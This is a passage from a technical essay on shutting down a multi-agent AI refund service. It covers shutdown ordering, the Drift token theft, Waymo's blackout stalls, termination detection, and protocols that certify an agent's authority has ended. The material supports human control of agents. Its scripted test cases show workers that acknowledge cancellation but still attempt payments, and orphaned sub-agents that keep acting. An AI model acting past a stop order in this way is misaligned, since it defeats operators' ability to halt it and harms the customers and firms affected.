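Running tasks in parallel saves time. One runbook for user-facing traffic had 79 tasks and 109 dependencies, but only 8 tasks were on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each must wait for the one before it. Facebook's engineers had spent four years shortening that path. Parallel work would save the refund service almost no time, because its five stages form a single chain.

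Over those four years, Maelstrom helped Facebook deal with more than 100 outages. When cut cables removed over 85% of one data centre's network capacity, operators moved most user-facing traffic in about 17 minutes and the rest in about an hour and a half. In another incident, a configuration change crashed every copy of a search program in one data centre. Monitoring detected the crash within 2 minutes and draining traffic from the data centre took 7 more, while finding the cause took 20. Moving the traffic before anyone understood the fault shortened the disruption to users by about 60%.

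Facebook's healthy data centres could take over the work, an advantage that most emergency shutdowns lack. This explains why Maelstrom treats a late task differently from how the six-step procedure does. If a task runs longer than 75% of its earlier runs, Maelstrom alerts an operator and holds back the tasks that follow until someone intervenes. Such stalls happened once in several dozen tests. Waiting is reasonable when the main harm is slower service, but a retailer that waited for an operator while a thief held its payment key would lose more money every minute.

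Maelstrom does allow for urgency in another way, by letting operators override weak dependencies in a disaster. Its designers label a dependency weak if breaking it would only make the service slower or less reliable, and strong if breaking it would produce wrong results. By this test, the fraud model's updates are a weak dependency and its checks are a strong one. Facebook at first hoped to automate the process fully, but its engineers found operators' judgement too difficult to encode.

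### A different order for each failure

Draining is sometimes the wrong response. Veeraraghavan and colleagues warn that if malicious or malformed requests caused an outage, redirecting them will spread it. Maelstrom therefore moves a small share of traffic first and checks the result. Letting the refund service's worker finish jobs that an attacker wrote would be an equivalent mistake.

Process plants settle these questions in advance with a cause-and-effect table. Engineers list the causes of a shutdown, such as high pressure in a vessel, along one side and the effects, such as closing a valve or stopping a pump, along the other. A mark where a row and column meet means that the cause triggers the effect. IEC 61511 requires a plant to specify the safe state for each automatic safety function and how quickly the function must reach it. The table is a common way to record the shutdown logic,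 and operators and engineers can check it line by line without reading code.

The automatic shutdown is one of several layers of protection. Others that Perez describes include an operator's response to an alarm, which comes before the shutdown, and relief valves and physical containment, which come after it. Each layer covers failures that the others may miss.

The table below for the refund service uses numbers instead of plain marks to show the order of actions. Actions with the same number happen at the same time.

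| Action | Breach | Data corruption | Power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring moving equipment to its safe state | – | – | 1 |
| Fence payments | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Revoke credentials | 2 | – | – |
| Stop copying records to other databases and backups | – | 1 | – |
| Stop the planner, the worker and updates to the fraud model | 3 | 1 | 3, after saving their work |
| Isolate the last good copy of the records | – | 2 | – |
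| Close intake and stop the email agent | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Close the order database | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If a breach and data corruption occur together, the engine can use the lower number for each action. This rule doesn't settle every combination. If a power failure and a breach occur together, the power failure is a reason to let the planner save its work, but that work may be forged because of the breach.

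**In a breach**, the engine fences payments first. The ordinary order would leave the worker running for four minutes, long enough to pay out 40 fraudulent refunds. The engine fences payments before credentials are revoked because the fence takes effect at one gate that the retailer controls, whereas revoking credentials may involve several firms. The retailer still needs to revoke them, because the gate can't stop a thief who uses the payment key from another computer. The engine then halts the agents without letting them finish, and preserves their memory and logs for investigators.

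The engine should first revoke any credential that can create others, or the attacker can replace each credential as the engine withdraws it. Delegation can make revocation easier. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) limits an agent's authority to the permissions held by every link in the chain that delegated to it. If the planner loses the right to approve refunds, every sub-agent it created loses that right too. This works only where the receiving service checks the whole chain, and many tokens in use today are accepted without that check, whoever presents them.

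**In data corruption**, the engine stops the copying of data first, because each copy may replace good records with bad ones. A standby database that runs only a few seconds behind will rarely avoid the corruption, so the last good copy is more likely to be a backup from before the fault. Routine backups can also delete that copy as they replace old backups with new ones. If the retailer keeps seven daily backups and notices the fault on the eighth day, none of them predates it. Isolating the last good copy prevents any component from writing to it and any schedule from deleting it.

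The components that write records have to stop at the same time. The planner normally saves its open cases to the order database as it stops, but it should now save them to a separate file, because saving them to the database would further change records that investigators need to examine. The queued jobs should stay unpaid, since the planner may have approved some of them based on false orders.

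In a power failure, the time available for shutdown depends on the battery. Suppose the retailer also has a robot arm that sorts returned goods, and the battery can run everything for 120 seconds. Draining the queue would take 240 seconds, which is too long. The other steps take 41 seconds in total: 5 to bring the arm to rest, 1 to close intake, 20 to save the planner's cases, 10 to wait for the 3 payment replies, and 5 to close the database. This leaves a margin for an old battery or a slow disk. The battery also has to power the network equipment, or the payment replies won't arrive.

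Moving equipment is stopped first because its failure can injure someone. Designers can reduce its need for the battery by choosing equipment that moves to its safe state when it loses power, as most process plants do. An example is a brake that a spring closes unless electricity holds it open.

If the operator doesn't yet know which failure has occurred, the engine can pause record copying and fence payments at the same time, since both are easy to reverse. It can leave the remaining steps until there is more evidence.

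### Revoking Drift's tokens

A theft in August 2025 tested the order of revocation across several hundred companies. Drift is an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift connect to customers' other systems without a password. Many customers had linked it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales records.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used them to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. Larsen, an analyst at Google, said more than 700 organisations were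 potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

The companies involved then cut off access in stages:

| Date in 2025 | Action | Access still open |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Drift's connections to other services |
| 28 August | Google revokes the tokens for Drift Email and disables Drift's connection to Google Workspace | Connections to services outside Google and Salesforce |
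| By 31 August | Salesforce disables its connections to Drift, then those to all Salesloft products | API keys that customers manage themselves |
| 5 September | Salesloft, having replaced the central keys behind its OAuth tokens, takes Drift offline | API keys that customers have not yet revoked |

The first revocations were made where someone had noticed the theft, and they reached its source 16 days later. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would give Drift new tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not mention the theft of the old ones. Investigators later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. A customer who reconnected promptly may have put a new token into a system that the attacker could still enter, although Salesloft said in August that it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity.

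Salesloft said at first that the theft affected only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues found on 28 August that the attacker had also used Drift Email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google accounts. This happened on 9 August, eleven days before the first revocation. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift, or connected to it, as potentially compromised.

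A safer order would have been to disable every Drift connection, remove the attacker from Drift's systems, replace the keys, and only then ask customers to reconnect. In Salesloft's defence, the evidence on 20 August pointed only to Salesforce, and a wider shutdown can disrupt customers' work. When Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's other products as a precaution, sales teams could no longer synchronise records or open their forecasts, and investigators found no misuse of those connections. But Drift held the tokens for both Salesforce and Drift Email, and a thief who can read one token in a store can often read the rest. Where a company stores its credentials is therefore a better guide to how many it should revoke than where misuse first appears.

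Salesloft could not revoke some credentials itself, so customers had to revoke their own API keys with each outside provider. The attacker had also searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys, and revoking Drift's tokens did not disable them. Each customer had to search its own records for secrets and replace any it found.

### Waymo's stalled cars

A component can also stop as its designers intended and still be dangerous. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The blackout caused a surge of confirmation requests,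 and cars waited in the road for answers.

SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled, some at dark intersections and others in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Stopping and asking for help is a reasonable safe state for one car on an ordinary day, but only if help comes soon and few other cars stop nearby. The remote workers were a shared dependency, like the order database in the refund service, because every car that stopped for help depended on them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 of these workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If each request took two minutes, 70 workers would need about 43 minutes to answer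 1,500 cars. The requests did not all arrive together, but the delays were long enough to block streets. The phone line for emergency services failed in a similar way, and a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo was also late to stop accepting new trips. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director testified that the cars had managed well early in the blackout and that requests for help increased as it continued into the evening. KTVU's *San Francisco mayor asked Waymo to remove robotaxis during outage* reports that the mayor asked the company to take its cars off the streets. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

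That is close to the order the six-step procedure would give, but by then many cars had already stopped in the road. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. He attributed the disruption to an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. If Waymo had stopped accepting rides then, the remote workers would have had fewer cars to help, and more of the fleet could have parked before the backlog formed.

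Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The cars now depend less on remote workers, which may help more than adding staff, because a large enough blackout could overwhelm any number of workers. Stopped cars can also need towing, however. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a San Francisco park. Some ran out of power while stuck and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

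## Unfinished work and proof that the shutdown is complete

Even when the shutdown engine stops components in a sensible order, some work may be in transit between them. Suppose that during a controlled stop, the planner sends one last refund, job 41, to the queue over a slow connection. Meanwhile, the worker finishes the 40 jobs already in the queue. When the engine then checks the planner, queue, and worker, each correctly reports that it has no work left. A minute later, job 41 reaches the queue and the worker pays it.

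A system has finished only when every component is idle and no message is travelling. *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms* (Matocha and Camp, 1998) explains why this is hard to check. The components share no clock, so the engine can't inspect them all at the same instant. Messages can also take any length of time to arrive, so waiting for a fixed period doesn't guarantee that none are still travelling.

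### Detecting the end of a computation

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, solved the problem by requiring each component to return one signal to the sender for every message it receives. The component must save its last signal for the component whose message first woke it, and may send that signal only once it is idle and has received a signal back for every message it sent. It may send the others at any time.

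Job 41 began as a case that the intake agent sent to the planner, so the planner must eventually send a signal back. Before it can, it needs a signal from the queue, which can't send one until job 41 arrives. While the job is in transit, the intake agent is therefore still waiting for its signal, which shows that work remains. After the worker pays the refund, signals pass back from the worker to the queue, then to the planner and the intake agent. The work is over when the intake agent has received every signal due to it.

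If the starting point is not waiting for any signals, no component is busy. This is because each busy component still has to send a signal to the component that woke it, which must also be busy or be the starting point. These links can't form a circle, because a component can't wake another before its own first message arrives. Following the links back from any busy component therefore leads to the starting point, which must still be waiting for a signal.

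This method works on a network of any shape, but the work has to begin at a single point and the components have to track debts from the start. In the refund service, a scheduler or an engineer might also start refunds, which would give the work more than one starting point. Matocha and Camp describe a later method that tracks debts separately for each starting point and then polls the starting points in rounds. A lost message is a harder problem because its signal never comes. The engine would then wait forever, although it would never wrongly declare the work finished.

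Friedemann Mattern's 1987 method counts messages instead. Each component keeps totals of the messages it has sent and received, and reports them when idle. One round of counting isn't enough. For example, the planner might report 41 jobs sent while job 41 is still travelling, then decide another case and send job 42, which overtakes job 41. The queue has then received the first 40 jobs and job 42, so it reports 41 received. The totals match even though job 41 hasn't arrived.

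Mattern therefore counts twice, starting the second round after the first has ended. The work is over if the total received in the first round, *R*₁, equals the total sent in the second, *S*₂. To see why, take any moment *t* between the two rounds. Totals only grow, and nothing can arrive before a component sends it, so

*R*₁ ≤ *R*(*t*) ≤ *S*(*t*) ≤ *S*₂.

If *R*₁ equals *S*₂, all four numbers are equal. In that case, no message was travelling at time *t*, and no component had received anything since it reported that it was idle. In the example, *R*₁ is 41 and *S*₂ is 42, so the engine keeps waiting. The method works even if messages arrive out of order, but the totals are useless if a component loses its counter in a crash.

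Matocha and Camp describe how Mattern later replaced the counts with shares of a single credit. Each message carries part of the sender's credit, and a component that becomes idle passes its credit to one that is still active. If job 41 carries a quarter of the credit, the components hold only three quarters between them, so none can collect the full credit and declare the work finished until the job arrives.

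K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport offered a more general tool in 1985, the consistent snapshot. It records the state of every component and connection so that every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. One component records its own state and sends a marker along each outgoing connection. When another component receives its first marker, it does the same, then lists the messages that arrive on each of its other incoming connections until a marker arrives on that connection.

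If the engine starts a snapshot while job 41 is travelling from the planner to the queue, the engine's marker might reach the queue before the job does, and the queue would record itself as empty. The planner records its state and sends its own marker to the queue behind job 41. The job therefore arrives before the planner's marker, and the queue lists it as a message in transit.

Components record their states at different times, so the snapshot may show a combination that never existed at any one instant. It can still reliably detect termination, because termination is a stable property, meaning that once it is true, it stays true. *Using Consistent Subcuts for Detecting Stable Properties* (Marzullo and Sabel, 1992) studies such properties as a class. If the snapshot shows that the work has finished, the work is still finished when the engine reads it. Otherwise, the engine takes another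 snapshot later. Chandy and Lamport's method requires each connection to deliver messages in order, because otherwise the marker could overtake job 41. Lai and Yang (1987) removed that requirement in *On Distributed Snapshots*.

### Quiescence, and what idle components leave behind

In 1990, Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee worked on a different problem, which was how to tell when one part of a system can be safely removed and replaced while the rest keeps running. They call a component passive when it has finished every exchange it started and will start no more, although it still answers other components. A passive component is quiescent when it is also not currently answering another component, and no other component has started, or will start, an exchange that needs it.

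To replace the fraud model, the retailer would make the worker and the planner passive, because both request scores from it. The intake agent could keep opening cases, so this approach is much less disruptive than stopping the whole service. However, it depends on components finishing their current exchanges and following the instruction to start no new ones. It is reasonable to assume they will during maintenance, but not after a breach.

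An idle system can also start working again without receiving a message. One of Matocha and Camp's rules is that only a message can wake an idle process. A job the retailer has scheduled to retry declined refunds at 03:00 breaks this rule, because a timer wakes it. Every component may be idle and every connection empty at midnight, and the refunds will still go out three hours later. A copy of the payment key on an engineer's laptop creates a similar risk, since it is neither a process nor a message. Another risk is that cancelled tasks still take effect, as some did in Khan's tests.

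A busy component may also be harmless. If the retailer's checkout also uses the fraud model to score new orders, the model can keep working after the refund service has stopped. A shutdown must therefore define quiescence by authority rather than activity. Quiescence means that nothing still running or waiting can cause a new effect under the authority that the engine ended.

### Proving that one authority has ended

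Zhu and Wang attempt to prove that a shutdown is complete, a condition they call root-scoped quiescence, with a protocol that does not let the coordinator declare its own shutdown complete. A root is an original grant of authority from which other permissions derive, such as the retailer's grant to the refund service. Ordinary signs of a stop are not enough to prove that the shutdown is complete. In their opening example, a controller receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the token and detects that the process has exited, but a queue has already accepted a message that will later cause an effect.

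The protocol has six steps:

1. **Retire the authority.** One entry in a durable record retires the current epoch number and raises it. From then on, nobody can issue, delegate or enlarge a permission under the old number. Work that already holds a permission can continue for the moment.
2. **Freeze the inventory.** The same entry fixes a list of every system, provider, point of effect and type of connection that the old authority can reach. It also fixes the exact list of messages that components have already sent under that authority.
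3. **Fence each provider.** Each one reads the entry and then refuses any new effect under the old number. It may have accepted some effects between the entry and its own fence. It has to issue a signed receipt for each of these, and for any earlier effect that was still unfinished.
4. **List what remains.** Each provider reports every task, credential, timer, reservation and queued message that depends on the old authority. Each must have ended, be unable to cause further effects, have a receipt from step 3, or have moved to another valid authority.
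5. **Match every message with one outcome.** The recipient may have accepted it into a listed task, a fence may have refused it, or it may have passed an expiry time that the recipient enforces.
6. **Combine the signed reports.** A separate verifier checks that the reports concern the same shutdown and inventory, and that together they cover everything on the list.

In step 3, each provider compares the order of events only within its own log, so the providers don't need synchronised clocks. In step 5, the verifier matches individual messages rather than totals, so job 42 can't be counted in place of job 41, as it was in the single round of counting.

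Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never certifies a shutdown too early if their assumptions hold. A late effect would need a permission under the old authority. Step 1 prevents anyone from creating new permissions, and the fences block any later use of old ones. A message could still be in transit when the providers report, but the frozen list includes it and the verifier waits for its outcome. Without that list, the reports could miss job 41 even if every provider were truthful.

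Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) covers how to check such evidence. As Zhu and Wang describe it, Lee's framework sorts the evidence into four kinds (authority, execution, commitment and operational state) and tests it against a specification written in advance. The framework doesn't carry out the shutdown, but it could be combined with the protocol. Lee's criteria would define what each report has to prove, and the protocol would stop the work and collect the reports.

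### Three verdicts and no credit for silence

The verifier gives one of three verdicts. The authority is **quiescent** if the evidence is complete and nothing remains open. It is **not quiescent** if the evidence shows a specific piece of live work, such as an unmatched message or an effect that a provider accepted after its fence. This verdict applies even if other reports are still outstanding. The authority is **indeterminate** if there is no known live work but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

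After a verdict of "not quiescent", the people handling the incident know there is something to find and stop. After "indeterminate", they have to get more evidence or isolate the silent component.

A timeout can't turn either of these into success. Zhu and Wang justify this by comparing a provider that has no work left with the same provider when it has one delayed task that will send a payment tomorrow. If the provider can neither list its tasks nor block their effects, the two cases look the same from outside. A verifier that declares success will be wrong in the second case, and waiting another hour won't help it tell them apart. Under this rule, a provider that never recovers can prevent the certificate from ever being issued.

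When a lease expires, what its holder can do changes. The verifier may accept the expiry as evidence of shutdown if the system where the holder's actions would take effect checks the time against a reliable clock, and if the expiry also applies to any permissions derived from the lease.

*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, treats deciding on a stop, sending the command, receiving it, applying it and observing the result as separate facts. Evidence of one doesn't establish the next. If a deadline passes without a reply, the outcome should be recorded as "unconfirmed".

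Abak also requires the report to give a separate outcome for every intended recipient. If the engine sends a stop to all seven components of the refund service and receives five confirmations and one refusal, the report must show the seventh component as unconfirmed. The engine has to list the expected recipients before it looks at the replies, or the report could omit a component that didn't reply. The report must also keep any command that had no recipients. If the engine orders "all sub-agents" to stop and the register lists none, there may have been no sub-agents, or the register may be incomplete.

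### Work that another authority also supports

When the retailer withdraws the refund service's authority, it should not stop work that has permission from another source. The fraud model, for example, is also used by the checkout. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives an exact rule for which agents should lose authority when someone withdraws a single delegation.

They draw an arrow from each agent to every agent to which it delegates authority. An agent is authorised if at least one chain of arrows reaches it from a trusted starting point. If *G* is the graph of all the arrows and *e* is the one withdrawn, the agents that lose authority are

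reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

where "reach" means all the agents a chain can reach and the backslash means "except for". In other words, an agent loses its authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn arrow. If the planner's delegation to the fraud model ends, the checkout's delegation still reaches the model, so the model keeps its authority.

Simpler rules revoke too much or too little. Revoking everything below the withdrawn arrow would stop the fraud model and interrupt the checkout, while a rule that covered only agents within the retailer's own systems could miss an agent at a courier firm whose only authority came from the planner.

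Liu, Yu and Jiang tested these rules on 500 runs of agent workflows in LangGraph, using 25 combinations of workflow and input. In 320 cases, an agent that lost one delegation still had another. VERA preserved the agent in all 320, while the rule that revokes everything below the arrow stopped it in all 320. Their formula defines the correct answer, so VERA's perfect score only confirms that the program implements the formula, and the simpler rules' errors are more informative. Across 1,960 withdrawals, revoking everything below the arrow gave the right result 35.7% of the time. The rule limited to one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed into another. The workflows were controlled examples, so these rates may not hold in ordinary use.

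An incident often requires several withdrawals at once, and calculating their effects separately can leave agents running that should stop. If the retailer withdraws both the planner's and the checkout's delegations to the fraud model, the model loses all its authority. But if the engine calculates each withdrawal separately, it treats the other delegation as still in place and keeps the model authorised. In tests on nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. The engine must therefore remove all the withdrawn delegations before it works out which agents remain authorised.

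VERA identifies the agents that lose authority but does not deliver the revocation or account for work they have already started. Its rule also assumes that any one chain of delegation is enough. Zhu and Wang handle both issues by recording, for each task, every minimal set of roots that could authorise it and the set it is using.

Suppose the fraud model is scoring a customer for the refund service, and the checkout needs the same score. Either root is sufficient, so the possible sets are {refunds} and {checkout}. The task can continue if the system switches it to the checkout's authority in one indivisible step. The new permission must be current and cover the same operation with no wider effects. The system then issues a single-use receipt for the switch.

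The task has to be explicitly switched from the refund service's authority to the checkout's. If it could have used the checkout's authority but was never switched, it is still running on the refund service's authority and blocks the certificate. Without this rule, an attacker could keep using the old authority by pointing to an alternative that nobody had approved for the task. If the retailer requires both the planner and the finance department to approve a large refund, there is only one set of authorities, {refunds, finance}, so withdrawing the refund service's authority stops the refund even though finance's approval is still valid.

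### The refund service after a breach

Suppose a thief has copied the payment key, so the retailer wants to stop everything without draining the queue. The 40 jobs are still waiting, 3 payments are awaiting replies, job 41 is in transit, and the retry job is scheduled for 03:00. The table shows how the verdict would change as evidence arrives.

| Time | Event | Verdict at that moment |
|---|---|---|
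| 12:00:02 | The engine retires number 7 and freezes the inventory, along with a list of sent messages that includes job 41 | Not quiescent, because the worker is still paying refunds |
| 12:00:03 | The gate and the queue raise their fences, the planner and worker stop, and the 40 jobs can no longer run | Not quiescent, because job 41 has no outcome and the retry job is active |
| 12:00:20 | The scheduler disables the retry job and signs a report | Not quiescent, because job 41 has no outcome |
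| 12:01:00 | Job 41 reaches the queue, which refuses it and records the refusal | Indeterminate, because the payment provider has not reported |
| 12:10:00 | The provider confirms that it has blocked the old key and lists the payments it accepted before doing so | Quiescent |

The fence at the gate stops the worker's payments within a second, so the retailer doesn't have to wait ten minutes for protection against its own agents. The provider's report matters because the gate can't stop the thief from using the key elsewhere.

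If the thief did send payments during those minutes, the provider has to list them along with the original 3. The verifier can still issue the certificate, because it certifies only that the old authority can't cause any more effects. Issuing it doesn't recover the stolen money, since undoing past effects is a separate task. The certificate also doesn't show that customers received the right refunds.

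If the network loses job 41, the message will never have an outcome, and the verdict will remain "not quiescent". The retailer can avoid this by giving every job an expiry time that the queue enforces. If the provider offers no reliable way to confirm that it has blocked a key and to list all the payments made with it, the verdict will remain "indeterminate", however carefully the retailer has shut down its own systems.

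### Tests and assumptions

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol on 17 scripted cases. In the most informative ones, a worker scheduled an effect, the test program sent a cancellation, and the worker acknowledged the cancellation but attempted the effect anyway. The table shows what else was in place when the attempt arrived.

| Protection in addition to the cancellation | Late effects accepted |
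|---|---|
| None | 2 of 2 |
| Retired authority | 1 of 1 |
| Retired authority and a fence | 0 of 2 |
| Retired authority and a fence, after the record restarted | 0 of 1 |
| Retired authority and a fence, with a process that had loaded the old record | 0 of 1 |

The comparison shows that the fence is the part that stops late work. Retiring the authority prevents new permissions, but it doesn't block an effect the worker has already scheduled.

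The other cases included open tasks, messages in transit, unresponsive providers and shared work. In one, the system refused a task that presented only one of the two roots it needed. All 17 outcomes matched what Zhu and Wang had specified, and the verifier issued no false certificates.

They also wrote a separate checker that shares no code with the system it checks, and it agreed with all 17 outcomes. They then made 44 altered versions of the records, for example by reordering events so that a message was sent after the shutdown had begun, and recalculated every checksum so that the altered records looked intact. The checker rejected all 44, which means it was checking the sequence of events as well as the checksums.

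The tests were small and ran locally, without network requests, real payments or outside providers. Their effects were harmless entries in a record. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and the alterations and wrote both programs, so the same misunderstanding could be present in all of them. The results support the protocol's logic but give little indication of how it would perform across several companies during an incident.

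Its usefulness also depends on what providers can supply. A provider has to block effects under the old authority at the point where it accepts them, list the ones it accepted earlier and sign the result. The usual cancellation functions don't do this, and both the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a standard for communication between agents, treat cancellation only as a request. Someone would have to build an adapter for each provider, and an adapter can't supply evidence the provider doesn't have.

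The assumption of a complete inventory is more dangerous because the verifier cannot detect when it is false. If the payment provider is listed but sends no evidence, the verdict is "indeterminate" and the retailer knows there is a gap. If the retailer forgot to list a tool, no report is missing, and the verifier can declare the authority quiescent while an agent is still using that tool. The tests could not reveal such an omission because Zhu and Wang wrote the inventories themselves.

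Abak therefore distinguishes a list that someone has only declared complete from one backed by evidence that it covers every route. For the refund service, the best evidence would come from blocking every unlisted route before any emergency, as Khan did with network connections.

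## Partial shutdown, inconsistent records and their repair

A shutdown is partial if even one component fails to stop, which happens often in a large system. If each of 100 components stops when ordered with probability 0.999, independently of the others, all of them stop with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. About 9.5% of shutdowns would therefore leave at least one component running. The figure is 0.7% for the refund service's seven components and 63% for 1,000 components. To bring it below 1% for 100 components, each one would have to stop 9,999 times in 10,000.

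Real failures often share a cause. If the 100 components sit behind ten network switches, and each switch has a 0.001 chance of cutting off everything behind it, only about 1% of shutdowns are partial, but each of those leaves at least ten components running.

### The states left behind

| State | Cause | Example in the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan | A component stops without stopping the tasks it started | The planner has stopped, but a sub-agent it created is still approving refunds |
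| Half-finished transaction | A component stops between two changes that belong together | The worker has sent a payment but has not marked the order as refunded |
| Request with an unknown outcome | The reply is late or lost | The 3 payments still await an answer from the provider |
| Copies that disagree | A component stops after updating only one copy | The main order database lists a refund that its standby copy lacks |
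| Two components in charge | A replacement takes over from a component that has lost contact but is still running | Two workers each pay the same refund |
| Corrupted backups | Routine copying continues after the corruption begins | Last night's backup contains orders that nobody placed |

The retailer has to stop orphans before engineers repair the records, since an orphan can change records during the repair. If two workers were in charge at once, the epoch numbers on their requests show which one had lost its authority, but both refunds have already gone out.

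When copies of the data disagree, the newest can be wrong, because the faulty component may have written it. Engineers need a record that the fault could not have changed. For refunds, this is usually the provider's own list of payments.

Corrupted backups take longer to repair. Suppose false orders began to appear on Monday morning and the retailer noticed on Wednesday. Restoring Sunday's backup removes the false orders along with nearly three days of genuine ones. Engineers then have to replay the log of later changes, leaving out the false orders and anything that depended on them. The restored database also has no record of payments the provider has made since Sunday, so engineers must add those before any worker reads it. *Always-On Agents* warns that after a rollback, an agent tends to word its requests slightly differently, so outside services may treat a repeat as a new request. A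 rollback can also restore a permission that the agent had already used up or lost.

### Two-phase commit

Databases have a standard protection against half-finished transactions, called two-phase commit. Suppose the retailer gives a refund as store credit, which requires a change in the order database and another in the credit ledger. The worker acts as coordinator:

1. **Prepare.** The worker asks both databases to prepare. Each one writes its change to disk, locks the affected records and votes yes if it can guarantee to complete the change later. Otherwise it votes no.
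2. **Commit.** If both vote yes, the worker records the decision to commit in its own log and tells both to complete the change. If either votes no or doesn't answer in time, the worker tells both to abandon it.

The weak point is the coordinator, which here is the worker. Suppose the engine kills the worker just after the order database has voted yes. The order database can't complete the change, because the ledger may have voted no, or abandon it, because the worker may already have sent the ledger the instruction to complete it. It has to wait with its records locked, so nobody can process another return on that order.

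The two databases can sometimes resolve the transaction between themselves. If one has received the decision, the other can adopt it, and if one has not yet voted yes, both can abort. But if both voted yes and received no decision, they remain blocked, because the worker coordinating them may have logged a commit and told the customer before it stopped. An engineer who forces a decision could contradict that log. A shutdown engine should therefore let a coordinator finish its second phase or, if it must kill the coordinator, preserve its log.

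Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, cite the risk of blocking as a reason not to use two-phase commit for AI agents. For the refund service, a more basic obstacle is that an outside payment provider is unlikely to lock its records while it waits for a retailer's worker.

The retailer can at least keep its own records consistent by using a transactional outbox, which Khan mentions as related to his gate. In a single database transaction, the worker marks the order "refund due" and stores the payment request. Another program later sends the stored requests. If everything stops halfway, the outcome of a request may be unknown, but the retailer will have a record of every request the provider received.

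### Sagas and compensation

A saga avoids holding locks for long by completing each step separately and pairing it with a compensation. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the pattern for databases in 1987. If step *Tⱼ* in the sequence *T*₁, …, *Tₙ* fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, from *Cⱼ*₋₁ to *C*₁.

For a refund, *T*₁ could mark the order as refunded, *T*₂ could take back the loyalty points from the purchase, *T*₃ could pay the customer, and *T*₄ could send the email. If the provider declines the payment, the system returns the points and then restores the order's earlier status. It undoes the steps in reverse because later steps may rely on earlier ones. If it restored the status first, the planner could start a second refund and take the points twice.

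Some effects cannot be undone. Once the email agent has told a customer that the money is coming, it can send a correction but cannot take back the first email. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts effects by whether the system can reverse or delay them. It carries out reversible ones, such as a hotel booking, immediately and holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole transaction is ready to settle. In a test with 1,000 emails, Atomix released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. This result depends on someone having labelled each tool correctly.

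Mohammadi and colleagues also tested recovery on customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Atomix finished 57% of 30 tasks with no leftover effects. A simpler method that restored checkpoints and replayed the work finished 53%, which is not a statistically significant difference, while a plain saga and five other methods finished between 0% and 7%. Atomix has a clearer advantage with emails because it holds them back, whereas restoring a checkpoint cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

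A compensation can fail. The provider may refuse to return the money, or the request to reclaim it may time out, which creates another unknown outcome. After a breach, the retailer has also revoked the payment key it needs to reclaim money, so it has to obtain a new one that the stopped agents can't use. When Atomix abandons a transaction, it labels each effect so that an operator can find what remains. "Clean" means that the compensation worked, "leaked" means that an irreversible effect had already gone out, and "unresolved" means that something is left to repair.

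Other agents may also have acted on the result before the saga reverses it. If the retailer has updated the fraud model using a false refund, reclaiming the money does not undo the update. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) forbid compensating a step while another effect that depends on it exists or is still pending. This prevents broken dependencies, but an irreversible later step can then prevent the earlier one from being reversed. Such conflicts are easier to settle in advance. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery sequence before an agent acts, so a person can inspect the sequence before approving the action.

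### Finding out what happened to the 3 payments

The retailer should start by looking up each unanswered payment in the provider's records, using the idempotency key that the worker attached to the original request. Suppose the provider lists the first payment as paid, the second as declined, and has no entry for the third. The retailer can settle the first two by copying their statuses into the order database.

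The missing entry is harder to resolve, because the request may still be in transit. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't settle this. A procedure that guarantees the refund is paid within *T* seconds if the original request never arrived must resend the request within that time. But the original may only be slow, taking effect after more than *T* + *λ* seconds, where *λ* is the delay before a payment appears in the provider's records. Until the worker resends, it can't distinguish the two cases, so it also resends when the original is slow, and the customer receives two refunds.

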